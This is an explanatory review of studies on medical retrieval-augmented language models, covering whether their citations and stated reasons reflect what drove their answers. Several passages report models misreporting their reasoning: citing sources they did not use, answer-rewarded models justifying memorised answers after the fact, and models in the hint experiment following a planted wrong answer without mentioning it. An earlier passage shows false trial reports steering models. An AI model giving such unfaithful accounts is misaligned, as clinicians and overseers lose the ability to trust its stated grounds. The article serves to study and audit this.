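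In a small experiment on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, Mo and colleagues tracked this process as the model read. They trained a probe to tell from the model's internal activity whether a word stood for a treatment or an everyday object. When the altered trials mentioned a toaster, the probe classified it as an object at first, but consistently as a treatment after about six mentions. This shift did not occur when the same word was scattered through random sentences from trial reports, so it depended on a coherent account of the toaster as a treatment.

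On a milder reading of the main result, the models were following instructions, since the prompts asked for an answer based on the article summaries. A model that reports what the articles found need not treat the toaster as a real therapy in any other context. In a diagnostic system, the model must instead work out what is wrong with a particular patient, and it receives a note that may contradict the retrieved text. False guidelines might have less influence there, but the study doesn't test this. Mo and colleagues also stress that developers usually want models to follow the supplied text.

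Outdated and conflicting medical evidence is common in practice. *When Evidence Contradicts* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) studied it with questions about 1,476 medicines, such as how to take them and what side effects they have. The correct answers came from official Australian patient leaflets, and the retrieved evidence came from PubMed abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. Five language models answered each question using one of three sets of five abstracts: those most similar to the question, those that contradicted the other candidate abstracts most, and those that contradicted them least.

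In one study, contradictions between very similar abstracts made the answers less consistent and less accurate. Abstracts with high similarity scores can still contradict each other, since one from 1985 and one from 2020 can match the same question equally well and recommend different doses. Contradiction may not explain the whole effect, however. Abstracts chosen for their contradictions may also be less relevant, and the program that detected contradictions compared single sentences, so two trials in different groups of patients could look contradictory when both were right.

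### Why strong influence can leave the average unchanged

Removing all the retrieved text often changes accuracy by only a point or two, yet a false trial report can lead a model to answer that mustard gas is a treatment. The size of the effect depends mainly on what the model would have answered without the retrieved text.

When a passage agrees with the answer a model would give anyway, removing it leaves accuracy unchanged, even if the model used it. When a passage supplies information the model lacks, or contradicts what it has learned, the same degree of attention to the passage produces a visible change. Exam questions mostly test established knowledge, which recent models have learned, so retrieved passages usually agree with the models' own answers. Mo and colleagues built their records so that the passages could not agree with what the model would have answered without them.

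Simple arithmetic explains much of the rest. Let *a* be the model's accuracy without retrieval, *g* the share of its wrong answers that retrieval corrects, and *h* the share of its right answers that retrieval spoils. The net change in accuracy is

(1 − a) × g − a × h

Suppose retrieval corrects 30% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. A model with 50% accuracy then gains 12.5 percentage points, one with 85% gains almost nothing, and one with 95% loses about three points. The rates are the same for all three, but the more accurate models have fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to spoil.

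Estimates derived from Kim and colleagues' confidence intervals fit this account. On the exam questions, conventional retrieval corrected about a fifth of each GPT model's wrong answers, and it spoiled about 6% of GPT-4o's right answers and 8% of GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4's loss therefore need not mean that it handles passages much worse than GPT-4o did. Retrieval had a larger effect on the smaller Llama model in both directions, correcting about 30% of its wrong answers and spoiling 22% of its right ones.

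Accuracy on such benchmarks is also a poor guide to the cases in which retrieval should matter most. Kim and colleagues note that these cases depend on recently updated guidelines, a hospital's own protocols or the patient's records, which a model can't have learned in training and few of which appear in public tests. If a diagnosis depends on a fact like the stopped blood thinner in the earlier example, removing every snippet that mentions it should change the prediction, however good the model is.

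## Do models cite passages they used, or passages that fit an answer they already had?

A model that could answer a medical question unaided will often cite a passage anyway, and the citation may be a post-rationalisation, attached to an answer the model already had. Some references come from memory. In the expert evaluation by Kim and colleagues, 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's matched none of the retrieved passages. The researchers checked some of these by hand and could not confirm that 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's existed.

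A clinician can catch an invented reference by looking it up, but this won't show whether the model used a real reference. Researchers have tested whether a model used a passage by altering the passage to see if the citations change, or by examining the model's internal activity while it answers.

### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues ran an early experiment of the first kind. They used Command R+, a language model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations, and general questions that people had typed into a search engine. For each question the model received five passages from Wikipedia. The experiment had four steps:

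1. Command R+ answered the question and cited passages for particular statements in its answer.
2. The researchers picked one cited statement, typically a fragment of two to four tokens (words or pieces of words), such as "Emperor penguin".
3. They appended this fragment to a document that did not support it.
4. They ran the model again and recorded whether it now cited the altered document for that statement.

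The model did not always repeat itself. The old statement recurred in 63–70% of the new answers, and the percentages below cover only those.

| Altered document | Question–answer pairs | Model cited it for the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Random document | 1,344 | 12% (116 of 936) |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalisation is common, and in their summary they put it at up to 57% of citations. That figure is the success rate of a fragment planted in one kind of document, not an estimate of how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. It would fall to roughly 36–40% if the denominator included the answers in which the statement did not recur.

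A model may move its citation for reasons other than post-rationalisation, because the altered document now contains the answer's words. A passage about penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" is poor evidence for a claim about the largest species, but a model that cites it might be treating the fragment as a clumsy statement of the answer. Matching words cannot fully explain the moved citations, since adding the same words to random documents moved citations far less often. Part of that gap may come from Cohere's prompt template, which has the model predict which documents are relevant before choosing which to cite, so an off-topic document is probably excluded early.

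The insertion may also change how the model arrives at its answer. If the model took its answer from the altered document in the second run, its new citation accurately reports where that answer came from. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the insertion has no such effect, and that only examining the model's internal states could confirm this.

Even without these problems, a moved citation would not show that the answer came from parametric knowledge. The document the model originally cited was still in the input, so the model could have taken the answer from it both times and cited the wrong document the second time. The second citation would then be unfaithful, but the answer would still rest on retrieved evidence. To tell these two explanations apart, the researchers would have had to ask the same questions without any documents.

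### A replication with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and four sets of general questions. They took four consecutive words from the model's sentence and planted them in another passage. They allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage could gain a citation only by displacing another. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead.

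Their main addition was a control run without the planted words, which they subtracted from the result:

effect = P(cites the passage, words planted) − P(cites the passage, no words planted)

For retrieved but uncited passages, the control rate is zero by construction. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model then gives its original answer because it always chose its most probable next word. The planted words moved 14.0% of citations on Natural Questions (the set that Wallat and colleagues used), 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. A rate from one collection of documents is therefore weak evidence about the rate on another, and clinical guidelines differ from all four.

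The control matters most for passages that the model already cites for something else. The researchers selected these passages because the model cited them, so its citation rate without the planted words was 100%. With the planted words, it cited them somewhere in the answer in 79–90% of cases, so that high rate is not evidence of widespread post-rationalisation. Wallat and colleagues also counted only citations for the planted statement, which reduces the effect to 11–20%.

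Khan and Bhuyan concede that their control does not rule out the rival explanation. The prompt tells the model to answer from the passages, and the planted words are in the passage, so the model may simply be following the prompt. They did not check by hand how often this explains the result. Both experiments do show that a few words can redirect a citation while the better source remains available, which is enough to make a citation an unreliable record of where an answer came from.

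### Does training for correct answers make citations worse?

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, which are language models trained to run their own searches. All three started from the same Qwen model and were rewarded mainly for correct final answers. Their citations moved about as often as the original model's. The study could have detected a change of about seven percentage points. The only significant difference was a 3.0-point rise for one agent on the web-based questions.

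Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) found a much larger effect in a medical study, *MedAgent-R1*. They trained a Qwen2.5-7B model to search guidelines, drug information and PubMed abstracts and to answer medical exam and research questions. Rewarding it only for correct answers raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of its claims that were uncited or not supported by the cited text rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model learned to answer from memory and fill in the justification afterwards.

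The two studies are compatible because they measured different things and started with differently trained models. Chen and colleagues' model had first been trained on examples filtered for well-supported claims, so the later training could weaken a tendency to support its claims that the plain Qwen model never had. They also measured citation correctness, as judged by another language model, and an unsupported claim could come from misreading a passage as well as from memory.

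They came closer to a causal test by replacing the retrieved evidence with irrelevant text. The model rewarded only for correct answers lost 5.18 points of accuracy, while a version also rewarded for supported claims lost 16.62. Most of the first model's correct answers evidently did not need the retrieved evidence. This is the closest thing to a test of post-rationalisation in medicine, but it uses exam-style questions, and because it compares averages, it cannot identify which citations were unfaithful.

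### Citation tests that look inside the model

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, proposed a method called MIRAGE that ignores the model's own citations and computes new ones from its internal workings. MIRAGE goes through the finished answer word by word and compares the model's probabilities for the next word with and without the retrieved documents. If the probabilities differ sharply, it marks the word as dependent on the documents. For each marked word, it then calculates the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in each word of the documents would affect the prediction. It cites the documents that contain the most influential words.

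One of their examples shows how this can expose an unused source. Asked about library alarms, a model answered that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms, but the document it cited describes using the code to stop a siren that has already gone off. A separate program that checks whether sources support an answer accepted the citation, probably because the wording was so similar. MIRAGE found no document that had influenced the sentence.

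The best version of MIRAGE agreed with human judgments in 86.7% of cases on short factual questions in five languages. But the human judges had marked which documents supported the answer, not which ones the model used, so the agreement shows only that the citations are plausible. The argument that they are also faithful depends on how the method works. Qi and colleagues tested no model with more than seven billion parameters, and the method needs access to a model's internals, which companies rarely give for commercial models.

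In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what leads a language model to cite. They asked Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that stated the answer and once with a similar sentence about something else. They then used activation patching, which copies pieces of internal activity from one run into the other, and measured whether the model became more or less likely to open a citation bracket.

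The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing. Reading "Uganda" in the document changed the model's internal activity at the word "Uganda" in the question, and copying the activity at that one word was enough to restore or remove the citation. The activity at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. Amplifying the components involved also restored over 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct.

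Van Dort and Heuss suggest that models may choose citations in parallel with answering, using a shallow match of names. If so, a clinical model could cite a guideline headed "Pulmonary embolism" because the disease name matches, whatever the guideline contributed to the diagnosis. The evidence for a separate process is incomplete, because they did not trace how the model produces its answers and so cannot say how far the two processes overlap. Name-matching also worked unusually well in their experiment, because the supporting document always named the subject of the question and the other document did not. A better test would have included a document that named the subject but lacked the answer, such as one about Uganda that omitted its capital.

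### When the model and the guideline both know the diagnosis

The guideline on pulmonary embolism states a rule that a language model probably learned in training, so the model could have made the diagnosis from either the guideline or its training alone. This is usually true for common diseases, and increasingly so as models improve. *CLEAR* (2026), a study of medical language models, found little benefit from retrieval when the model's knowledge from training was already strong, which is consistent with the results on medical exam questions.

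Philosophers call an outcome with two sufficient causes overdetermined. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, then the house would have burned without the first fire and also without the second. By the ordinary test of asking what would have happened otherwise, neither fire caused the damage, which is absurd. An invented example transfers the puzzle to the woman with the swollen calf. The table gives the probability of pulmonary embolism with and without the guideline, for the real model and for an imaginary copy that never learned the rule:

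| | Guideline in the input | Guideline removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model that knows the rule | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Copy that never learned the rule | 0.86 | 0.35 |

A removal test covers only the first row, where the guideline has no effect. In the second row, the same passage raises the probability by 0.51. "The guideline caused the diagnosis" can therefore mean at least three things. It is false if it means that the diagnosis needed the guideline, and true if it means that the guideline would have been enough in a model without the stored knowledge. It can also mean that the model based its diagnosis in this run on the guideline rather than on its stored knowledge. The table can't show whether that happened, because it contains only inputs and outputs.

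Wallat and colleagues' definition of a faithful citation allows this last meaning, so a citation can still count as faithful if the diagnosis stays the same when the cited passage is removed. MIRAGE is stricter in practice. If the model would have written "pulmonary embolism" with the same confidence without the documents, MIRAGE's first stage finds no dependence on them and it produces no citation, even if the model read the rule in the guideline.

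Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) examined cases of this kind directly in *Context or Knowledge*, though with facts such as capitals and chemical symbols. Four language models read a one-sentence document, answered a question and then identified whether the answer came from the document or from their own knowledge. When the document stated a fact the model already knew, the model named the document as its source in at least 92% of cases. When the document was irrelevant, the model usually named its own knowledge.

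To find out what these reports depend on, the researchers edited the intermediate results that a language model stores for each word it reads and uses to process later words. They made these edits after the model answered but before it was asked about its source. In the main experiment, replacing the stored results for the document never changed the report, even though the model could quote the new document correctly. The researchers then took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the stored results for the question and answer from one run to the other. Every report switched to match the run the results came from.

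This is evidence against the simplest account of post-rationalisation, in which a model finishes its answer and then searches the documents for one that agrees, because the reports depended on something the model had already stored while answering. Van Dort and Heuss's finding also counts against that account, since the match that drives the citation is already present when the model reads the question. But the stored trace may record only that a document containing the answer was available, not that the model used it. Afendulev and colleagues say their experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

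There is some evidence that the same internal signal is linked to which source a model actually uses. When the researchers pushed it towards "own knowledge" as the models answered, 51% of one model's answers and 71% of another's switched from a false statement in the document to the true fact in memory. The researchers could see the switch only because the two sources disagreed.

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared the internal states of nine models with and without a document, and could often tell whether the document was old enough to have been in the training data. A hospital could use this signal to flag guidelines that a model has probably memorised and so might not have needed to read. But Yu and colleagues stress that the signal does not certify which source the model used for a particular answer.

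When a retrieved guideline and the model's training are each sufficient to produce a diagnosis, no existing test can determine which one the model used. A system could still accurately report that the guideline supports the diagnosis and that the model gives the same diagnosis without it. The problem mainly concerns external knowledge, because the patient's own records are not in the training data.

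### Is an unused but correct citation a fault?

Some developers would say it hardly matters which source produced the answer. A guideline is equally good or bad evidence however the software found it, and a clinician can read it and compare it with the patient. Doctors do something similar when they recognise a disease at a glance and look up the criteria afterwards. *MedCite* (2025), a system for medical questions, openly takes this approach. Its language model first answers without citations, and the system then searches PubMed for them. The researchers chose this design after comparing it with references that the models supplied themselves, which can be wrong or invented. Because the citations are added after the answer, they cannot be faithful in the causal sense, though a reader can still check them all.

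Kim and colleagues' data give this view some support, because checking citations does reveal something about errors. When Llama-3.1-8B cited a relevant passage, 6.0% of its statements were false, compared with 14.7% when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o the figures were 2.9% and 4.8%. A clinician who noticed an irrelevant citation would have reason to be more careful, particularly with the weaker model. It would usually be a false alarm, though, since even then most statements were true. (The experts counted a passage as relevant if it contained a fact that the whole answer needed, so some "irrelevant" passages may have supported the statement beside them.)

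The opposing argument is that a correct citation can hide a bad reason for a diagnosis. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, looked for such reasons in five language models, though they tested patient findings rather than retrieved passages. They showed the models many combinations of each patient's findings and measured how strongly each model preferred one diagnosis over its closest competitor. Five medical reviewers examined 130 of the strongest effects from one dataset and judged 111 medically valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid or shortcut-like. In some of the invalid cases, the statement that a patient had not travelled recently made a model more confident of asthma or of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder.

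A model can take a shortcut and still reach the right diagnosis. In one case of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, a family history that named the disease greatly increased a Qwen model's preference for the diagnosis. The model still ranked it first when the researchers deleted that line. If the system had also displayed a sound guideline on myasthenia gravis, a clinician would have seen nothing wrong, yet the same shortcut could mislead the model about the next patient with an affected relative. The simplest removal test, which removes one finding at a time, detected none of the 11 invalid effects, and testing findings in pairs detected four. The comparison somewhat favours larger combinations, because the reviewers' sample came from an analysis of up to three findings at once.

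Feto and colleagues found similar grounding scores for right and wrong classifications, which suggests that a citation the model didn't use may also fail to show that a diagnosis is wrong. Most diseases share symptoms with others, so a guideline for the wrong disease can still seem to fit the patient.

Each side is right about a different use of the citation. A clinician who reads the guideline, reassesses the patient and reaches their own diagnosis loses little if the model never used the passage, because the conclusion no longer depends on the model. A busy clinician who accepts the diagnosis because the source is reputable is treating the citation as evidence that the model is reliable, and a passage the model didn't use provides no such evidence. The problem is therefore partly how the system presents the passage. If the model ignored the guideline, "diagnosis based on this guideline"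 would be false, but "this guideline agrees with the diagnosis" would still be true.

### What US regulation asks for

US law touches on the same ambiguity. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions does not count as a medical device and so escapes review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One of the conditions is that health professionals can "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. (Others exclude, for example, software that analyses medical images.)

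The word "basis" could mean the medical grounds for a recommendation or what caused the software to produce it. A correct guideline that the software did not use is a basis only in the first sense. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026, favors information that a professional can read and assess. It recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's logic or methods, the data they used and how they validated the software. It also recommends that the software point out relevant facts about the patient, including missing data. The guidance does not require a test of whether a cited passage influenced an individual recommendation.

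A developer could come closer to meeting the condition by showing a relevant guideline beside each diagnosis, without knowing whether the model used that guideline. Showing it isn't enough, because the professional must also be able to understand how the software applies it to the patient. But the condition assumes that people who can review the basis for a diagnosis will do so and will notice when the basis is wrong, and experiments with clinicians give reason to doubt this.

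### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) tested the assumption in a randomised survey of 457 hospital clinicians. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Some saw only an AI model's predictions, and others also saw heat maps marking the parts of the chest X-ray behind each prediction. For some patients, the researchers used deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

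| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 |
| Standard predictions with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 |
| Biased predictions with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to biased predictions, and the confidence interval, from −2.7 to 7.2, includes zero. This result is awkward for both sides of the dispute. The clinicians could review the explanations but mostly did not benefit from them. Yet the heat maps pointed to irrelevant parts of the image, as a faithful explanation of a bad prediction should. Such a warning is of little help to readers who don't recognise that the model is using a shortcut.

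In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of explanation on 220 physicians who read chest X-rays with AI advice. One drew a box around the suspicious area. The other showed similar images from earlier patients, a visual counterpart to retrieved evidence. When the advice was right, the physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with boxes and 85.3% with similar images. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with similar images, so neither kind of explanation protected most physicians from bad advice.

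Both studies used images, and reading a guideline takes different skills from judging a heat map. Text may be easier to check, but it may also be more persuasive, because a sound guideline contains nothing that would make a reader suspicious. Neither study compared passages that had influenced a prediction with passages that merely agreed with it. A direct test would show clinicians the same wrong diagnosis and the same guideline, but tell only some of them that the model gives this diagnosis even without the guideline. It would then compare how many in each group reject the diagnosis.

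## When a medical language model states its reasons, do those reasons drive its answer?

A language model can explain a diagnosis without retrieving anything, either by citing facts in the patient's description or by writing out its reasoning step by step before it answers (a chain of thought). Several studies have tested such explanations on medical questions, but none tested retrieved snippets. They removed the facts a model cited, or edited its written reasoning, and checked whether the answer changed.

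The methods of these studies apply directly to retrieval traces, because citing a patient's low oxygen saturation as a reason is the same kind of claim as citing a snippet. The results apply less well, because a cited patient fact is closer to record evidence than to a guideline, and most of the studies used exam questions, which are much shorter than a hospital record.

### Removing the facts that a model cites

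In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six language models 150 medical exam questions from MedQA. Each model wrote its reasoning, listed three to five clinical concepts as the basis for its answer and chose one of five options. The researchers deleted the cited concepts from the question one at a time, asked again after each deletion, and counted a concept as causal if the answer changed. Only 23.3% of the cited concepts met this criterion.

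On average, 39.8% of the concepts cited for wrong answers counted as causal, compared with 21.2% for right answers. The researchers had also asked every question ten times without changes, and models that answered more consistently tended to have a lower share of causal concepts (a rank correlation of −0.466). Bolla and colleagues infer that models can reach right and consistent answers through shortcuts, then justify those answers in plausible clinical language.

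A simpler explanation is that some of the answers changed by chance. The models chose their words partly at random in the repeated runs, and they may have done so in the removal test too. The researchers report no control in which they removed nothing.

An invented example shows how large a gap chance alone could produce. Suppose a model ignores every removal. On 80 easy questions it picks the right option 95% of the time and one particular wrong option otherwise, and on 20 hard questions it picks the right option and one particular wrong option equally often. In the first run it gets about 86 questions right and 14 wrong. In the second run about nine of the right answers change (10%), and so do about nine of the wrong answers (63%). The removal test would show a bigger gap between right and wrong answers than the real one, even though no concept had any effect. The correlation with consistency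 would appear for the same reason.

### How much of the 23.3% could be noise?

The published figures allow a rough check. Bolla and colleagues repeated each question and also had GPT-4o-mini reword it three times without changing its content, then recorded how often the answer changed.

The repeated runs give a second estimate. If a share *a* of the runs give the most common answer, the chance that two runs disagree lies between 1 − a and 1 − a² − (1 − a)²/4. The upper limit applies when the model is equally unsure on every question and its other answers spread evenly over the four remaining options.

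| Model | Answer changed after removal | Answer changed after rewording | Two identical runs disagree (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 14% | 8–15% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% | 8–15% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% | 4–8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% | 17–30% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% | 27–45% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 14% | 9–17% |

Averaged over the six models, rewording changed 22.5% of answers, nearly the same as the published 23.3% for removal. (The removal scores in the table average 25%.) But for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma, removing a cited concept changed the answer at a rate well above both estimates of noise, so some of the concepts they cited probably did matter. For the other three models, removal changed the answer no more often than rewording did. The last column assumes that the removal test used the same random sampling as the repeated runs, which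 the paper does not state.

In one of the paper's worked examples, GPT-4o-mini answered a question about a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. The five concepts it listed included DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and hypoparathyroidism, a hormone deficiency that the syndrome can cause. Both counted as causal, yet the vignette as printed names neither, because the model inferred them from the baby's features. If the researchers deleted only explicit mentions, they had nothing to delete, and the change of answer must have been noise. The example does not show whether they deleted anything else. If these two concepts did not count as causal, the score for this question would fall from three out of five to one out of five. The model also changed its answer to this question after one of the three rewordings.

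Differences in wording may mostly explain why models that agree on an answer cite different concepts. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts, and Bolla and colleagues warn that models can therefore agree without sharing any reasoning. But a single model that answered the same question repeatedly shared only 3–13% of its concepts between runs, which is about as much overlap as between two different models.

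Subtracting the noise would lower the share of cited concepts that counts as causal. But the test misses repeated concepts and changes in probability too small to change the answer, so the share that actually mattered could be higher or lower than 23.3%.

### Why an unchanged prompt is not a sufficient control

Repeating the unchanged question measures random variation between runs, but not how a model reacts to different wording, which can be a larger source of error. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 MedQA questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed 14.1% of its answers, a statistically indistinguishable rate. The gender swaps alone therefore don't show that gender influences the model's diagnoses.

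Yang and colleagues then re-examined MedPerturb, a benchmark whose creators had concluded that language models are sensitive to a patient's gender and style of writing. The models read 100 patient descriptions and decided, for example, whether the patient could manage at home. Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of edit on three such decisions with two Llama models, giving 24 combinations. In 14 of these, the edit had a larger effect than repeating the same prompt. In 12 of those 14, the effect was no longer clearly larger when compared with that of paraphrases that changed about the same share of the words.

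Matching the amount of text changed matters because larger rewordings change more answers. For the decision about managing at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the text altered 6% of one model's answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% altered 14%. Bolla and colleagues' rewordings restructured the whole question, so they may have produced more noise than a test that deletes a few words would. In a test of retrieved snippets, removing an irrelevant snippet of the same length can take the place of a matched paraphrase.

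A paraphrase baseline can also be too strict. Yang and colleagues point out that a small change of wording in a clinical text can shift its emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable, so some of the "noise" may be a reasonable response to a different description. An effect no larger than this noise may therefore still be real. The method can still detect large effects. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the two models changed 87% and 96% of their answers.

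### Comparing real effects with claimed effects

A design that Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Walk the Talk?* copes much better with random variation. It compares how strongly each concept affects a model's answers with how often the model's explanations say that it did. For 30 MedQA questions about patients, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. GPT-4o listed the concepts in the question, such as "the patient's vital signs upon arrival".
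2. For each concept, GPT-4o rewrote the question so that a reader could no longer determine it, leaving the rest alone.
3. The tested model answered the original question and every rewritten version 50 times each.
4. The researchers measured the real effect of each concept as the shift in the distribution of answers, and its claimed effect as the share of explanations that presented it as an influence.
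5. They calculated the correlation between the real and the claimed effects.

The shift in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q(y) ln[q(y) / p(y)], where p(y) is the probability of answer *y* to the original question and q(y) is its probability after the concept is removed. The divergence is zero if removing the concept leaves the probabilities unchanged, and about 0.31 if it changes the split between two answers from 90:10 to 60:40.

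Comparing distributions in this way avoids the error in the simple removal test. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, whether or not the question mentions the patient's fever. A single run with the fever and a single run without it will disagree 48% of the time, so a test based on single runs will count the fever as causal in nearly half of its trials. With 50 runs of each version, the estimated effect should be close to the real effect, which is zero.

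Fifty runs still leave some sampling error, and most questions have only a few concepts from which to calculate a correlation. Matton and colleagues therefore fitted a single Bayesian hierarchical model to all the questions. They assumed that concepts of the same type, such as symptoms or test results, tend to have effects of similar size, so evidence from one question helps stabilize the estimates for others. The drawback is that the model pulls the estimated effect of an unusually influential symptom towards the average for symptoms.

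A correlation of 1 would mean that the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their real effects on the answers, and a correlation of 0 would mean there is no such relation. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 (90% interval 0.18 to 0.77), GPT-4o scored 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59). The intervals overlap too much to establish that the two newer models were less faithful. The lower ends of all three intervals are just above zero, which suggests that the explanations carried some information about what drove the answers, though perhaps very little.

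In one question, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses food and fluids. The options for her long-term care include cognitive behavioural therapy and psychiatric treatment in hospital. The concept with the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer was her mental state on arrival (alert and oriented), with an effect of 0.32. The model's explanations would have seemed reasonable to a clinician, but they never mentioned her mental state and always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

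However, the estimates for single questions are weak. The faithfulness score for this one was −0.27, with an interval from −0.75 to 0.22. For GPT-4o, her mental state had one of the largest effects, and it was only 0.04. When a model gives nearly the same answers whatever the researchers remove, the correlation depends on tiny differences between effects, which may be one reason the newer models scored lower.

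Matton and colleagues did not include a paraphrase control, so the criticism by Yang and colleagues also applies to their study. Running each version 50 times removes chance differences between runs, but not the effect of the rewriting itself on a model's answers.

### Blanked-out facts and planted hints

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in newer commercial models. The researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and supported each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with "REDACTED" and asked again. They describe this as removing a reasoning step, but they removed the fact about the patient that the step cited. The answer changed in 10–12% of trials.

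This study also lacks a control with nothing removed, and its examples show how repetition can hide an effect. In one, a baby boy with silver hair has "recurrent bacterial infections", and GPT-5 or another model quoted this phrase as its first piece of evidence.

When the researchers blanked out the phrase, the model lost no information, because the next sentence still showed that the patient had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections.

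In Afolabi and colleagues' data, removals harmed answers more often than they improved them, though the researchers conclude the opposite and treat it as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. For GPT-5, blanking a quotation corrected 31% of wrong answers and spoiled 5% of right ones. But the model had only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones, so the removals corrected the equivalent of about 2.5 answers and spoiled about 4.6. Accuracy fell for all three models, from 92% to 90% for GPT-5, from 86% to 78% for Claude and from 89% to 84% for Gemini. Chance would also produce the high correction rate among wrong answers, as in the invented example above.

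Their experiment with hints gives much stronger evidence. The researchers added a line to the question stating that a particular wrong option was correct:

| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

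Between 72% and 82% of the answers changed, far too many to be noise. The hint clearly caused most of the changes, but two of the three models explained their answers without mentioning it. A program searched the explanations for typical phrases, so it may have missed some subtle acknowledgements. Even if a model has good reason to trust a user who states the correct answer, a faithful explanation would have to mention the hint. Claude followed the hint equally often whether or not it acknowledged it, so acknowledging the hint didn't make it more cautious.

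Something similar could happen with retrieval. An old letter in the record that names a diagnosis might act as a hint, while the model's explanation lists only the patient's symptoms. The experiment did not test this, and a letter has less authority than a statement of the correct answer.

In another experiment, the prompt contained three solved examples in which the right answer was always option B. This pattern rarely misled the models, which chose B in only 1–2% of cases when the right answer to the next question was a different option. Their explanations never mentioned the position of the options, but there was hardly any influence to report.

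Finally, five physicians and ten lay readers rated the models' replies to 30 medical questions from Reddit on a scale from 1 to 5. The physicians' average ratings for medical accuracy ranged from 3.49 for Gemini to 4.03 for GPT-5. Lay readers' ratings for trustworthiness ranged only from 3.83 to 3.98. Across each model's 30 replies, trust rose with medical accuracy for Gemini (a correlation of 0.47) but hardly at all for GPT-5 (0.03) or Claude (0.12). The physicians' ratings measure the quality of the replies, although Afolabi and colleagues describe them as measures of faithfulness. The comparison does show that lay readers' trust is a poor guide even to accuracy.

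### Editing the written reasoning

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) altered the chains of thought that 14 language models had written for questions from four medical benchmarks. They cut the reasoning short, deleted or reordered steps, replaced a key word or inserted a neutral sentence. Each model then continued from the altered text and gave an answer. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and for 11 of the 14 models the change was within 1.6 percentage points. In a separate comparison, nine models with openly available weights did about as well when they answered without writing any reasoning.

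The models could evidently answer these questions without the exact text of their reasoning, but it is less clear whether they used that text the first time. The question remained in the input, so a model could detect a bad step and work out the answer again, just as it can use parametric knowledge when a retrieved snippet is removed. Individual answers can also change without affecting average accuracy.

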